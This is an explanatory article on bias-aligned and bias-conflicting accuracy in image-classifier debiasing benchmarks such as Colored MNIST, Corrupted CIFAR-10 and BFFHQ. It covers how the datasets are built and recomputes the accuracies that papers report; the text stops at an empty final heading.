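# Bias-aligned and bias-conflicting accuracy on synthetic debiasing benchmarks

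## What are bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples?

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures to assign categories to new ones. If an irrelevant feature of the training pictures correlates with the category, the classifier may come to depend on it. Researchers study this fault, and test remedies for it, by planting such a feature on purpose. For instance, they give each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 its own colour in the training pictures, then test the classifier on digits in the wrong colour. A test image is bias-aligned if its planted feature matches its category, and bias-conflicting if the feature matches a different category. Papers report accuracy on the two kinds separately, and the usual evidence that a remedy works is a rise in accuracy on bias-conflicting images.

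### A digit classifier that may only use colour

MNIST is a standard collection of grey handwritten digits. Suppose someone colours it so that 99% of the sevens are green, and each other digit is paired with its own colour in the same proportion. A network trained on these images then scores 99% on new ones coloured the same way. It could reach that score by recognising the shapes of the digits, or by using colour alone, in which case it labels every green image "7" and misclassifies only the 1% of images that don't have their digit's usual colour.

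A classifier that uses only colour can even score higher on this test than one that recognises shape. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on digits whose colours were unrelated to the digit, so only shape could help, and it reached 96.41% accuracy. A colour lookup would beat it by more than two points on a test set where colour matches the digit in 99% of images.

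In *REPAIR*, Li and Vasconcelos (2019) drew each digit's colour from a normal distribution around a mean for its class, trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and tested it on both coloured digits and the original grey ones. The narrower the distributions, the better colour predicted the digit. At the narrowest settings, accuracy on grey digits fell close to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, while accuracy on the coloured test set stayed high. They argue that more data of the same kind would not help, because the bias comes from how people collect the images, and test sets are normally collected the same way. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about auditing a finished model with held-out data that shares the training correlation.

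Grey digits are an imperfect test, though, since a network trained only on coloured digits may fail on them partly because they are unfamiliar. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, avoided this problem by recolouring the test digits with one training colour at a time. The ordinary network then tended to predict particular digits for each colour, regardless of shape. Similar colours also produced similar mistakes. The training colours for 1 and 3 were teal and a nearby blue, and their error patterns overlapped. As with bias-conflicting examples, the shapes and colours in these images had both appeared in training, and only the combination was new.

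### The definition

The target attribute is the property the classifier is meant to predict, here the digit. The bias attribute is a second property, here the colour, that correlates with the target in the training data but does not define it. A shortcut is a rule that predicts the label well on the data at hand without doing the intended task. A planted bias is a correlation between the two attributes that a dataset's makers introduced deliberately. A natural shortcut is a correlation that arose unintentionally during data collection, as when most photographs of boats also show water.

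Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or "vanilla" training, minimises the average error over the training images with no correction for bias. Nothing in that objective favours shape over colour. Kim and colleagues point out that many decision boundaries can separate a strongly biased training set perfectly, and that colour is the simpler feature to extract.

Nam and colleagues turned this picture into a definition. They describe each image $x$ by a set of attributes, one of which is the target $y$. A dataset is biased if it meets two conditions. First, some other attribute $a_b$ nearly determines the target, which they write as $H(y \mid a_b) \approx 0$. The symbol $H$ stands for conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the digit that remains once the colour is known. With ten equally common digits, 99% of them in their own colour and the rest spread evenly over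 the other nine colours, about 0.11 bits of uncertainty remain out of an initial 3.32. Second, there must be an unintended decision rule, $g_b$, that works from the bias attribute. For coloured digits $g_b$ is the lookup table: green means 7, and so on for the other colours. Then

- $x$ is bias-aligned if $g_b(x) = y$;
- $x$ is bias-conflicting if $g_b(x) \neq y$.

The hypothetical rule $g_b$ determines whether an image is bias-aligned or bias-conflicting, regardless of whether any real classifier follows it. Sorting the images therefore requires knowing the rule. Someone who plants a bias knows the rule exactly, but sorting collected photographs involves judgement. For BAR, a set of action photographs that they gathered themselves, Nam and colleagues picked six typical pairings of action and place, such as climbing on a rock wall, and treated images outside those pairings as mostly conflicting.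 Some collected images may carry no strongly misleading cue. These images are bias-neutral and fit neither group.

The share of training examples that are bias-conflicting is the bias-conflicting ratio. Papers often state its complement, so "99.5% aligned" means a ratio of 0.5%. The notation is no help here, because recent authors use the Greek letter $\rho$ for both quantities. It is the conflicting share for Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, and the aligned share for De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*

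### The label belongs to an example and a rule together

Whether an image is bias-aligned or bias-conflicting depends on which bias attribute usually accompanies its label in the dataset. The same image of a green 7 is aligned in a dataset where green is assigned to sevens and conflicting in one where green is assigned to twos. Within a single dataset, the same bias attribute can appear in both aligned and conflicting examples. In BFFHQ, a set of face photographs, most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men, so a photograph of a woman is aligned if she is young and conflicting if she is old.

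Mertia and colleagues base a method on the reasoning that if two images from different classes have the same bias value, one must be bias-aligned and the other bias-conflicting. This is true when there are two classes and two bias values, as in BFFHQ. It fails for ten digits, because a green 3 and a green 4 are both bias-conflicting if green is aligned with another digit.

With two planted rules, one image can carry two labels at once. Multi-Color MNIST puts one colour on the left half of the background and another on the right, and each colour has its own correlation with the digit. De Moura Matos and colleagues report an ordinary network's accuracy for every combination:

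| Left colour | Right colour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| aligned | aligned | 100.0% |
| aligned | conflicting | 97.2% |
| conflicting | aligned | 30.3% |
| conflicting | conflicting | 5.2% |

This network's accuracy barely drops on digits that conflict only with the right-hand rule, but it usually misclassifies digits that conflict only with the left-hand rule. Labeling both kinds "conflicting" would hide this difference.

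Which attribute counts as the bias depends on the task. Nam and colleagues swapped the roles in their coloured digits, asking the network for the colour and treating the digit as the bias. The aligned images stay the same under this swap, since a green 7 matches the pairing whichever attribute is the target. But the correlation harmed accuracy substantially only when the target was the digit. On test images without the correlation, the network that had to name the digit scored 50.34%, against 96.41% after unbiased training. The network that had to name the colour scored 99.97%, against 100%. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Learning from Failure* (2020), one referee pointed out that the digit is the nuisance for someone who wants a colour classifier, so a method that suppresses whatever a network learns quickly still needs a person to decide that this attribute is the unwanted one.

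### Why researchers split the test set

To find out what a classifier depends on, researchers need test images on which the candidate rules disagree. Nam and colleagues build a test set with equally many images for every combination of digit and colour, so colour carries no information about the digit. Accuracy on this set is called unbiased accuracy. They then remove the bias-aligned images and measure bias-conflicting accuracy on the rest. Accuracy on the removed images is bias-aligned accuracy.

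Unbiased accuracy, the mean of aligned and conflicting accuracy, is low when a network classifies digits by colour, but the two separate figures show the problem more clearly. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained an ordinary network on coloured digits with no conflicting examples. It scored 99.96% on aligned test images and 0.56% on conflicting ones. The mean is 50.26%, which could also come from a mediocre digit classifier, whereas the separate figures suggest a nearly perfect colour classifier. Random guessing would get about 10% of the conflicting images right, but this network does far worse because following the colour gives the wrong answer on every one of them.

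Accuracy on aligned examples matters too, because a correction for bias can go too far and reduce it. A referee for *Learning from Failure* noted that the corrected model reached only about 60% on the aligned images of Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small object photographs in which each class is associated with one kind of image corruption. The referee asked whether improving accuracy on conflicting images had to lower it this much on aligned ones. Seo and colleagues similarly criticize earlier papers for reporting only conflicting accuracy on some datasets. Readers of those papers cannot tell whether a classifier ignores the cue or has merely become worse on aligned images.

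A neighbouring line of research divides the test set more finely. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, define a group as one pair $g = (y, a)$ of label and bias value, and they aim to minimise the worst group's expected loss:

$$R_{wg}(\theta) = \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $\ell$ its loss on one example, and $P_g$ the distribution of examples in group $g$. The corresponding metric is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Ten digits in ten colours make 100 groups. The bias-aligned pool contains ten of them, and the bias-conflicting pool contains the other ninety. If all groups are the same size and a classifier gets 90% accuracy in 89 of the bias-conflicting groups and 0% in the last, its bias-conflicting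 accuracy is 89% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Worst-group accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy of either pool, and the worst group may be in the bias-aligned pool.

With two classes and two bias values, there are only two bias-aligned groups and two bias-conflicting groups, so the measures are closer together. They can still rank methods differently. When Nam and colleagues predicted heavy make-up in celebrity photographs, with gender as the bias attribute, their method had higher unbiased accuracy than Group DRO, a method that trains for the worst group (66.20% against 64.88%), but lower bias-conflicting accuracy (45.48% against 50.24%).

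### The corrections that researchers score this way

Researchers use these accuracies to compare several families of methods. Some methods train an auxiliary model to rely on the bias and give more weight to the training images it gets wrong, since those are probably the bias-conflicting ones. Learning from Failure, by Nam and colleagues, is one example.

Other methods use bias labels, which record the value of the bias attribute for each training image. Researchers can use these labels to give rare combinations more weight. Kim and colleagues used them to penalise the network when a second network could recover the colour from its internal features.

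A third approach generates the missing examples. Seo and colleagues detect the likely bias attribute, then use an image-editing model to change either that attribute or the class (for example, by turning a picture of a young woman into one of an old woman).

The last family of methods works on the model's internal representation, the list of numbers a network computes from an image before classifying it. These methods find a direction in the representation that corresponds to the bias concept, such as a water background, and remove or suppress it. Vitry and colleagues do this in a trained model without changing its weights, while Zhao and colleagues apply a comparable projection during training.

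### From coloured digits to a convention

Two 2019 conference papers introduced the practice of planting colour in MNIST for this purpose, and Nam and colleagues credit both. Kim and colleagues, whose preprint appeared in December 2018, planted a bias in the training images and kept the test images free of it. They also reported a measurement similar to the later bias-conflicting score. They built two training sets from pet photographs, one of bright dogs and dark cats and the other of dark dogs and bright cats. An ordinary network trained on the first set scored 92.54% on the general test set but 74.98% on the second set, where the brightness of each animal was reversed. Li and Vasconcelos tested on grey digits, which lack the colour cue, wrote of "shortcuts", and corrected the problem by resampling the training data.

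Neither paper used a stated rule to sort images into aligned and conflicting. Nam and colleagues introduced the rule and both terms in 2020. They also reported unbiased and bias-conflicting accuracy in separate tables, at several ratios.

The convention was still in use in 2026. Seo and colleagues, at the ACM Web Conference, report aligned and conflicting results in separate columns for four datasets. De Moura Matos and colleagues, at the computer-vision conference CVPR, train on biased data and test on unbiased data. They use worst-group accuracy as a separate measure for a text dataset. Mertia and colleagues, in an October paper, define their method using the terms "aligned" and "conflicting" but evaluate it by overall and worst-group accuracy. One of their test sets is UrbanCars, which contains pictures of vehicles with a planted background and a planted accompanying object. A simple classifier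 on top of CLIP, a large pretrained image model, got 81.18% of the pictures right overall and 38.71% in the worst group, where the background and object both matched the wrong class.

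## How are the datasets built and the bias-conflicting ratio set?

To plant a bias, a dataset's makers pair each class with a value of the bias attribute and choose how often to break the pairing. Papers then refer to the dataset by a name and a bias-conflicting ratio, such as "Colored MNIST, 0.5%". Different papers have used that description for training sets with about 300, 249 and 230 bias-conflicting digits, so it does not identify a single set of images. Versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10 differ enough to change the same method's accuracy by more than eight points.

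### The general recipe

Nam and colleagues use the same procedure for coloured digits and corrupted photographs. They choose a bias attribute with as many values as there are classes, and a one-to-one map $g$ that gives each class its own value, for instance green for the digit 7. The colour lookup table $g_b$, which defines bias-aligned examples, is this map read backwards. A training image with target value $a_t$ then receives the bias value $a_b$ with probability

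$$p_{\text{train}}(a_b \mid a_t) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{align}} & \text{if } a_b = g(a_t) \\[4pt] \dfrac{p_{\text{conflict}}}{|\mathcal{A}_b| - 1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}_b|$ is the number of bias values. The probabilities $p_{\text{align}}$ and $p_{\text{conflict}}$ add up to 1, and $p_{\text{align}}$ is larger. The bias-conflicting ratio is $p_{\text{conflict}}$.

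With ten digits and a bias-conflicting ratio of 0.5%, $p_{\text{align}}$ is 0.995, and each of the nine other colours has a probability of 0.005/9, or about 0.00056. MNIST has 60,000 training images, roughly 6,000 per digit. Out of 6,000 sevens, about 5,970 are green and 30 are some other colour, which is three or four sevens in each of the other colours. The full training set contains about 59,700 aligned digits and 300 conflicting ones, and those 300 are spread across 90 combinations of digit and colour.

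In a balanced test set, by contrast, 10,000 digits include 1,000 aligned and 9,000 conflicting ones.

The bias disappears when $p_{\text{align}}$ equals $1/|\mathcal{A}_b|$, because every bias value is then equally likely for every class. With ten colours this happens at a bias-conflicting ratio of 90%, and with two genders at 50%. The strength of the cue can therefore differ between datasets with the same ratio. At a ratio of 20%, knowing a digit's colour reduces the uncertainty about the digit from 3.32 bits to 1.36. In a balanced dataset with two classes and two bias values, the same ratio reduces it from 1 bit to only 0.72.

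### Colored MNIST

Nam and colleagues pick ten colours by drawing red, green and blue values at random, and use them in all their experiments. They draw each digit's colour separately from a normal distribution whose mean is one of the ten colours and whose covariance is $\sigma^2 I$, so the three channels vary independently by the same amount. They try standard deviations $\sigma$ of 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. Smaller values keep the ten colours more distinct, which makes the colour cue easier to learn. The results in their main tables match those for the last of four difficulty levels, which appears to be $\sigma = 0.005$.

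In this version the digit is coloured and the background stays black. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, also colour the foreground. Other datasets, such as Multi-Color MNIST, colour the background instead. A background covers much more of the image than a pen stroke, and its colour does not follow the digit's shape.

A better-known dataset with the same name, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), has only two classes, digits below 5 and digits 5 or above. The paper flips the label for a random 25% of the images, then colours each image red or green to match this noisy label, except in 20% of cases in one training set and 10% in another. In the test set, the colour contradicts the label 90% of the time.

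Because of the flipped labels, a classifier that recognises every digit scores only 75% on this task. One that uses colour alone scores 80% and 90% on the two training sets and 10% on the test set, so colour predicts the training labels better than perfect digit recognition does. Scores on this task are not comparable with scores on the ten-class version. The ten-class labels are clean, so a classifier could in principle get every image right from shape. Papers on the ten-class version also rarely set the bias-conflicting ratio above 5%, whereas it averages 15% in the two-class training data.

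### Can a "conflicting" digit get its own colour?

Nam and colleagues' formula excludes the paired colour when assigning colours to conflicting digits. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021) also exclude it in *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment*, using the paired colour with probability $\rho$ and one of the other colours otherwise. Kim, Lee and Choo (2021) write in *BiaSwap* that they sample the colours of conflicting digits uniformly at random, but they don't specify whether the paired colour is among the options.

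If it is, some of the supposedly conflicting digits come out aligned. With $K$ equally likely bias values, a stated ratio $r$ produces a true ratio of

$$r_{\text{true}} = r\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

For ten colours, a stated 5% becomes 4.5%. With only two bias values, the true ratio would be half the stated one.

The image counts that Lee and colleagues published in 2021 suggest that this happened in their coloured digits but not in their corrupted photographs. The percentages below follow from their counts:

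| Stated ratio | Colored MNIST, aligned / conflicting | True ratio | Corrupted CIFAR-10, aligned / conflicting | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 54,751 / 249 | 0.45% | 44,832 / 228 | 0.51% |
| 1% | 54,509 / 491 | 0.89% | 44,527 / 442 | 0.98% |
| 2% | 54,014 / 986 | 1.79% | 44,145 / 887 | 1.97% |
| 5% | 52,551 / 2,449 | 4.45% | 42,820 / 2,242 | 4.98% |

All four ratios for Colored MNIST are about a tenth too low. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If each of 55,000 digits had a 5% probability of conflicting, the expected number would be 2,750, with a standard deviation of about 51. The dataset has 2,449, which is 301 fewer. If the colours were drawn at random with the paired colour included, about 2,475 digits would conflict, which is close to the actual count. The paper doesn't describe the draw, so this explanation is inferred from the counts.

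Later papers reused these datasets. *SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) refers readers to the 2021 repository for its data, and *Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists the same counts. The "0.5%" ratio for coloured digits in both papers is therefore also about 0.45%.

The discrepancy probably has little effect on the published accuracies compared with other differences between the experiments. At a stated ratio of 5%, Nam and colleagues reported an unbiased accuracy of 77.63% for ordinary training, while Lee and colleagues reported 82.17% in 2021, even though the 2021 training set had the lower true ratio. The two groups used different learning rates and may have used different colours. But a tenth fewer conflicting examples could still matter in a close comparison between methods if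 one paper copies its baseline scores from another that built the data differently.

### Corrupted CIFAR-10

The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The corruptions, such as blur, noise or artificial frost, come from a robustness test by Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who also defined severity levels for each.

Nam and colleagues made two versions. The first uses snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, spatter, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, pixelation and saturation. The second uses four kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle), five kinds of blur (Gaussian, defocus, glass, motion and zoom), and "original", which means no corruption. One class in the second version therefore consists mostly of uncorrupted photographs, and the lack of corruption is the cue for that class.

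In 2021 Lee and colleagues introduced a third list, with six corruptions from the snow-and-fog version and four from the noise-and-blur version. Kim and colleagues kept the snow-and-fog list for BiaSwap. In the order in which the two papers print their classes and corruptions, the pairs are:

| Class | BiaSwap | Lee and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | snow | brightness |
| Car | frost | contrast |
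| Bird | fog | Gaussian noise |
| Cat | brightness | frost |
| Deer | contrast | elastic distortion |
| Dog | spatter | Gaussian blur |
| Frog | elastic distortion | defocus blur |
| Horse | JPEG compression | impulse noise |
| Ship | pixelation | saturation |
| Truck | saturation | pixelation |

The two lists share six corruptions, but none is paired with the same class in both. For example, an artificially brightened plane is bias-aligned in the 2021 dataset but bias-conflicting in the BiaSwap dataset.

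The choice of list greatly affects accuracy. Lee and colleagues ran the Learning from Failure method on all three versions at a ratio of 1%. Its unbiased accuracy was 41.54% and 42.32% on the two older lists, but 33.07% on the new one. Their own method lost between seven and eight points in the same comparison. Comparing a score from one version with a new result on another could therefore show a large improvement when the methods perform equally well, or hide a real one.

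A dataset's name and ratio also don't specify how severe the corruption is. Nam and colleagues test four levels of severity. As with the digits, their main results match those at the highest level, where the corruption is easiest to recognise and the object hardest. Lee and colleagues use the most severe of the five levels that Hendrycks and Dietterich defined. Kim and colleagues also say they use the highest severity in BiaSwap, but number it 4. They may be counting from zero, or they may have adopted the four-level scale of Nam and colleagues, whose released code has named settings for ratio and severity and uses "severity4" in its example command.

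### Biased face datasets

BiaSwap, by Kim and colleagues, introduced BFFHQ, a dataset whose bias comes from the selection of photographs, with no images altered. The photographs come from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of 70,000 portraits annotated for attributes such as age and gender. BiaSwap defined "young" as 10 to 29 and "old" as 40 to 59, then selected 19,200 training images in which 99% of the people were young women or old men. The evaluation set has 2,000 images with both attributes evenly distributed.

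BFFHQ, which BiaSwap and the 2021 paper by Lee and colleagues both describe as a real-world dataset, contains real photographs, but its near-perfect correlation between age and gender is planted. Its makers chose the strength of that correlation, just as the makers of a coloured-digit dataset choose the colour of each digit. The age ranges also leave out everyone in their thirties, which makes the two classes easier to separate than a single cut-off age would.

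Papers disagree about which attribute the classifier should predict on BFFHQ. BiaSwap, Lee and colleagues (2021) and Hwang and colleagues all define age as the target and gender as the bias attribute. Hong and colleagues instead describe BFFHQ as a male/female classification problem, and they interpret their network's attention to the cheeks as a sign that it uses this region to recognise gender. If they trained on the usual labels, the network was predicting age and their interpretation is wrong.

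As with digit and colour, swapping the target and bias attributes leaves the image counts unchanged but can change the accuracies considerably. Hwang and colleagues tested both arrangements on UTKFace, another set of face photographs. Ordinary training reached an unbiased accuracy of 92.00% with age as the target and gender as the bias, but 74.09% with gender as the target and age as the bias.

Nam and colleagues set no bias-conflicting ratio for CelebA, because the correlation was already present in the collected photographs. The dataset has 202,599 photographs of celebrities and 40 annotated attributes. They predict either blond hair or heavy make-up, with gender as the bias attribute, training on the official training split of 162,770 images and testing on the official validation split of 19,867. The test images don't contain equal numbers of each combination either, so they compute the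 accuracy for each pair of target and gender and average the four results. Zhao, Chen and colleagues instead use a biased version of CelebA with 99% aligned images. A "CelebA" result can therefore refer to the correlation as collected or to a much stronger one that researchers imposed.

### How many images each ratio leaves

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, published separate counts for training, validation and test images. A validation set is a group of images that researchers hold back from training and use to choose settings. Each cell gives the number of aligned images, then the number of conflicting ones:

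| Ratio | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, validation | BFFHQ, training | BFFHQ, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 44,770 / 230 | 4,970 / 30 | 17,910 / 90 | 1,990 / 10 |
| 1% | 44,500 / 450 | 4,950 / 50 | 17,820 / 180 | 1,980 / 20 |
| 2% | 44,100 / 900 | 4,900 / 100 | 17,640 / 360 | 1,960 / 40 |
| 5% | 42,750 / 2,250 | 4,750 / 250 | 17,100 / 900 | 1,900 / 100 |
| 20% | 36,000 / 9,000 | 4,000 / 1,000 | 14,400 / 3,600 | 1,600 / 400 |

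The test sets are the same at every ratio. Colored MNIST has 1,037 aligned and 8,963 conflicting test digits, about the split expected from colouring 10,000 digits at random with ten colours. BFFHQ has 1,000 aligned and 1,000 conflicting test images. The training row for Colored MNIST at 1% adds up to 44,950, while the other rows add up to 45,000, so the aligned count is probably a misprint for 44,550.

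Some of these training sets contain very little evidence against the shortcut. At a 0.5% conflicting ratio, the 230 conflicting digits provide only two or three images for each conflicting combination of digit and colour. BFFHQ has only 90 conflicting images, but they cover just two combinations, young men and old women, so each has about 45. The validation sets contain even fewer conflicting images. With ten conflicting faces, one more mistake lowers the bias-conflicting accuracy by ten points.

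Lee and colleagues (2022) state that they follow the 2021 version of Colored MNIST, but their training sets contain about 45,000 digits, with another 5,000 for validation, while the 2021 training sets contain 55,000. Their bias-conflicting counts are also close to the stated ratios, whereas the 2021 counts are a tenth too low.

BFFHQ has changed in a similar way. The BiaSwap version has 19,200 training images, and 1% of them are bias-conflicting. The 2021 version has the same total but only 96 conflicting images, a ratio of 0.5%, and its test set has 1,000 images. The 2022 version has 18,000 training images and comes in five ratios. At 1%, an ordinary network classified 51.03% of the conflicting faces correctly in BiaSwap and 57.26% in the 2022 paper. The data may not be the only reason for this gap, because BiaSwap used images 128 pixels wide and the 2022 paper used images 224 pixels wide.

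### Why 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 percent?

The usual ratios match the settings in *Learning from Failure*, where Nam and colleagues trained on data that was 99.5%, 99%, 98% and 95% bias-aligned. Lee and colleagues used the same four settings in 2021 but stated them as bias-conflicting shares (0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%), and Hwang and colleagues followed them. The ratios are a convention, not based on measurements of how often shortcuts fail in collected datasets.

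Very low ratios are useful because they make the shortcut almost perfectly reliable in training, so a network gains little by learning anything else. Since the total number of images stays roughly fixed, a lower ratio also leaves fewer conflicting examples, with less variety in their shapes, objects or faces. Lee and colleagues argued in 2021 that networks tend to memorise such a small group instead of learning the features that define the class.

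In their 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues criticise the usual range of ratios as too narrow. Conflicting examples never made up more than 5% of the training data in the earlier studies they review, although real datasets may well contain more. They therefore added the 20% setting, in which colour alone still predicts the correct label for four out of five training digits.

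## What do the reported accuracies mean and how do they fit together?

Papers on these benchmarks usually report unbiased and bias-conflicting accuracy but leave out bias-aligned accuracy, which readers can calculate from the other two. On coloured digits with a bias-conflicting ratio of 0.5%, Learning from Failure raised conflicting accuracy from 28% to 63%, while the calculated aligned accuracy fell from about 100% to about 62%. Overall, this could be a large improvement or a slight loss, depending on the share of aligned images in the test set, which varies among papers that report "unbiased accuracy".

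### How the three accuracies are related

Take a task with $K$ classes, each paired with one of $K$ bias values. In an unbiased test set, one image in $K$ is bias-aligned and the rest are bias-conflicting. If $A$ is aligned accuracy, $C$ conflicting accuracy and $U$ unbiased accuracy, then

$$U = \frac{1}{K}\,A + \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) C.$$

With two classes, $U$ is the plain average of $A$ and $C$. With ten classes it is $0.1A + 0.9C$, so conflicting accuracy counts nine times as much as aligned accuracy. The network that Seo and colleagues trained on fully biased digits had 99.96% aligned and 0.56% conflicting accuracy. It would score 10.5% on a test set with colours independent of the digit, whereas the plain average of its two accuracies is 50.26%.

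Solving for the aligned accuracy gives

$$A = K\,U - (K-1)\,C,$$

which for ten classes is $10U - 9C$. The calculation also works for averages over several training runs, as long as both figures come from the same runs. It magnifies errors, though: a mistake of 0.1 points in $U$ shifts the result by a full point.

Small departures from perfect balance matter for the same reason. If a share $s$ of the test images is aligned, overall accuracy is $sA + (1-s)C$. The 2022 test set of Lee and colleagues has 1,037 aligned digits out of 10,000, so $s$ is 0.1037. Their ordinary network scored 34.61% overall and 27.04% on conflicting digits at a ratio of 0.5%. Calculating aligned accuracy from these scores gives 100% with the true share, but an impossible 102.7% if $s$ is rounded to 10%.

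### Reference scores

A few imaginary classifiers help in reading real results:

| Classifier | Aligned | Conflicting | Unbiased, 10 classes | Unbiased, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the cue | 100% | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Guesses at random | 10% or 50% | 10% or 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Avoids the class the cue points to, otherwise guesses | 0% | 11% or 100% | 10% | 50% |
| Ignores the cue and recognises 80% of targets | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

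Where a cell has two values, the first is for ten classes and the second for two.

The first three classifiers have the same unbiased accuracy because the cue carries no information about the class in an unbiased test set. No rule based on the cue alone can beat $1/K$ on such a set. A classifier that scores higher has learned something about the target, but it may still be using the cue.

A network with conflicting accuracy near $1/K$ isn't necessarily guessing. On the snow-and-fog version of Corrupted CIFAR-10, at a ratio of 0.5%, the ordinary network of Nam and colleagues got 10.50% of conflicting images right, almost exactly chance. But its unbiased accuracy of 17.93% implies about 85% on aligned images, so it was mostly classifying images by their corruption and occasionally recognising the object.

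With two classes, a classifier that always predicts the opposite of the class associated with the cue gets every conflicting image right. On BFFHQ, it could label every woman "old" and every man "young" and score 100% on a test set with only conflicting faces.

### What Learning from Failure gained and lost

Nam and colleagues reported unbiased and conflicting accuracy for five methods on Colored MNIST. The table shows their results at a ratio of 0.5%, the aligned accuracy these imply, and the score each method would get if half the test images were aligned. HEX tries to remove texture information, and REPAIR and Group DRO use bias labels.

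| Method | Conflicting | Unbiased | Aligned (implied) | Half aligned, half conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.15% | 35.34% | 100% | 64.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 63.49% | 63.39% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| REPAIR | 57.27% | 56.40% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| Group DRO | 57.07% | 59.67% | 83.1% | 70.1% |
| HEX | 35.05% | 41.38% | 98.4% | 66.7% |

Compared with ordinary training, Learning from Failure gained 35 points on conflicting digits and lost more than 37 on aligned ones. Its unbiased accuracy still rose by 28 points, because with ten classes, conflicting images count nine times as much as aligned ones. On a test set split equally between the two, it would score about a point below ordinary training, and Group DRO would score highest.

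REPAIR and Group DRO have nearly the same conflicting accuracy, but their implied aligned accuracies are more than 34 points apart. The REPAIR figure is less certain than the others because the paper gives the best result of four variants, and the best variant may not have been the same for both measures.

The loss matters most if the classifier will see images like those it trained on. With 0.5% conflicting digits, ordinary training would score about 99.6% and Learning from Failure about 62.5%. Learning from Failure scores higher only when more than about 52% of the images are conflicting.

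Some of this loss is unavoidable for a network that stops using colour. But a network can score much higher than 62% from shape alone, since the same kind of network reached 96.41% when its training colours were unrelated to the digits.

A likely reason for the shortfall is the way the method weights training images. With $f_B$ for the biased auxiliary network and $f_D$ for the corrected one, each image gets the weight

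$$W(x) = \frac{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y)}{\mathrm{CE}(f_B(x), y) + \mathrm{CE}(f_D(x), y)},$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when a network assigns the correct class a low probability. Suppose the corrected network has a loss of 0.5 on two images. If the biased network has a loss of 0.01 on the aligned one and 5 on the conflicting one, their weights are about 0.02 and 0.91. The corrected network therefore learns mostly from the conflicting digits, and at this ratio there are only about 300 of them.

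Nam and colleagues plotted learning curves for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting digits. The corrected network reached about 80% on each, which they took as evidence that it had learned the intended attribute. But their main tables omit aligned accuracy. The implied figures for Corrupted CIFAR-10, 59% at a ratio of 0.5% and 58% at 1%, agree with the roughly 60% that a NeurIPS referee questioned.

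Learning from Failure doesn't always reduce aligned accuracy this much. For predicting blond hair in CelebA, with gender as the bias attribute, the two-class formula gives an aligned accuracy of 88.0% for ordinary training and 87.2% for Learning from Failure. Conflicting accuracy rose from 52.52% to 81.24%. The calculation of aligned accuracy assumes that the conflicting score, like the unbiased one, gives equal weight to each combination of hair colour and gender.

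### A direct measurement of the loss

Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022) measured aligned accuracy directly in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*. Their own method, DebiAN, alternates between training a classifier and a second network. The second network splits the images of each class into two groups on which the classifier's performance differs as much as possible, and the classifier then gives more weight to the group where it does worse.

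Li and colleagues also reran Learning from Failure with its released code but could not reproduce the published results, a problem they noted other users had reported. At a ratio of 0.5%, the rerun scored 54.13% on aligned digits and 57.11% on conflicting ones, against 100% and 7.92% for ordinary training. The drop in aligned accuracy was therefore even larger than the published figures imply. They attribute this drop to the method's weighting, which they think focuses too heavily on conflicting images.

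Their "unbiased accuracy" for these digits is the plain average of aligned and conflicting accuracy, although there are ten colours. Recalculating it with weights of 0.1 and 0.9 reverses part of the ranking. The table includes PGI, an earlier method that infers bias groups and then penalises the classifier for predicting differently across them:

| Method | Aligned | Conflicting | Plain average, as reported | Ten-colour weights |
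|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.00% | 7.92% | 53.96% | 17.1% |
| Learning from Failure, rerun | 54.13% | 57.11% | 55.62% | 56.8% |
| PGI | 99.86% | 27.01% | 64.44% | 34.3% |
| DebiAN | 100.00% | 24.83% | 62.41% | 32.3% |

DebiAN beats Learning from Failure by almost seven points on the plain average of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting accuracy, but it would lose by more than 24 points if colour were independent of the digit. The plain average is a reasonable way to weight both kinds of image equally, but it describes a test set in which colour still predicts the digit half the time. A classifier that used only colour would score 50% on that test set, compared with 10% by chance.

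The difference is even larger with two planted colours. On Multi-Color MNIST, Li and colleagues gave equal weight to accuracy on each of the four combinations of aligned and conflicting colours, and reported averages of 57.4% for ordinary training and 72.0% for DebiAN. If both colours were independent of the digit and of each other, 81% of test images would conflict with both rules, and ordinary training would score about 16% and DebiAN about 29%.

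### Which images are in the test set?

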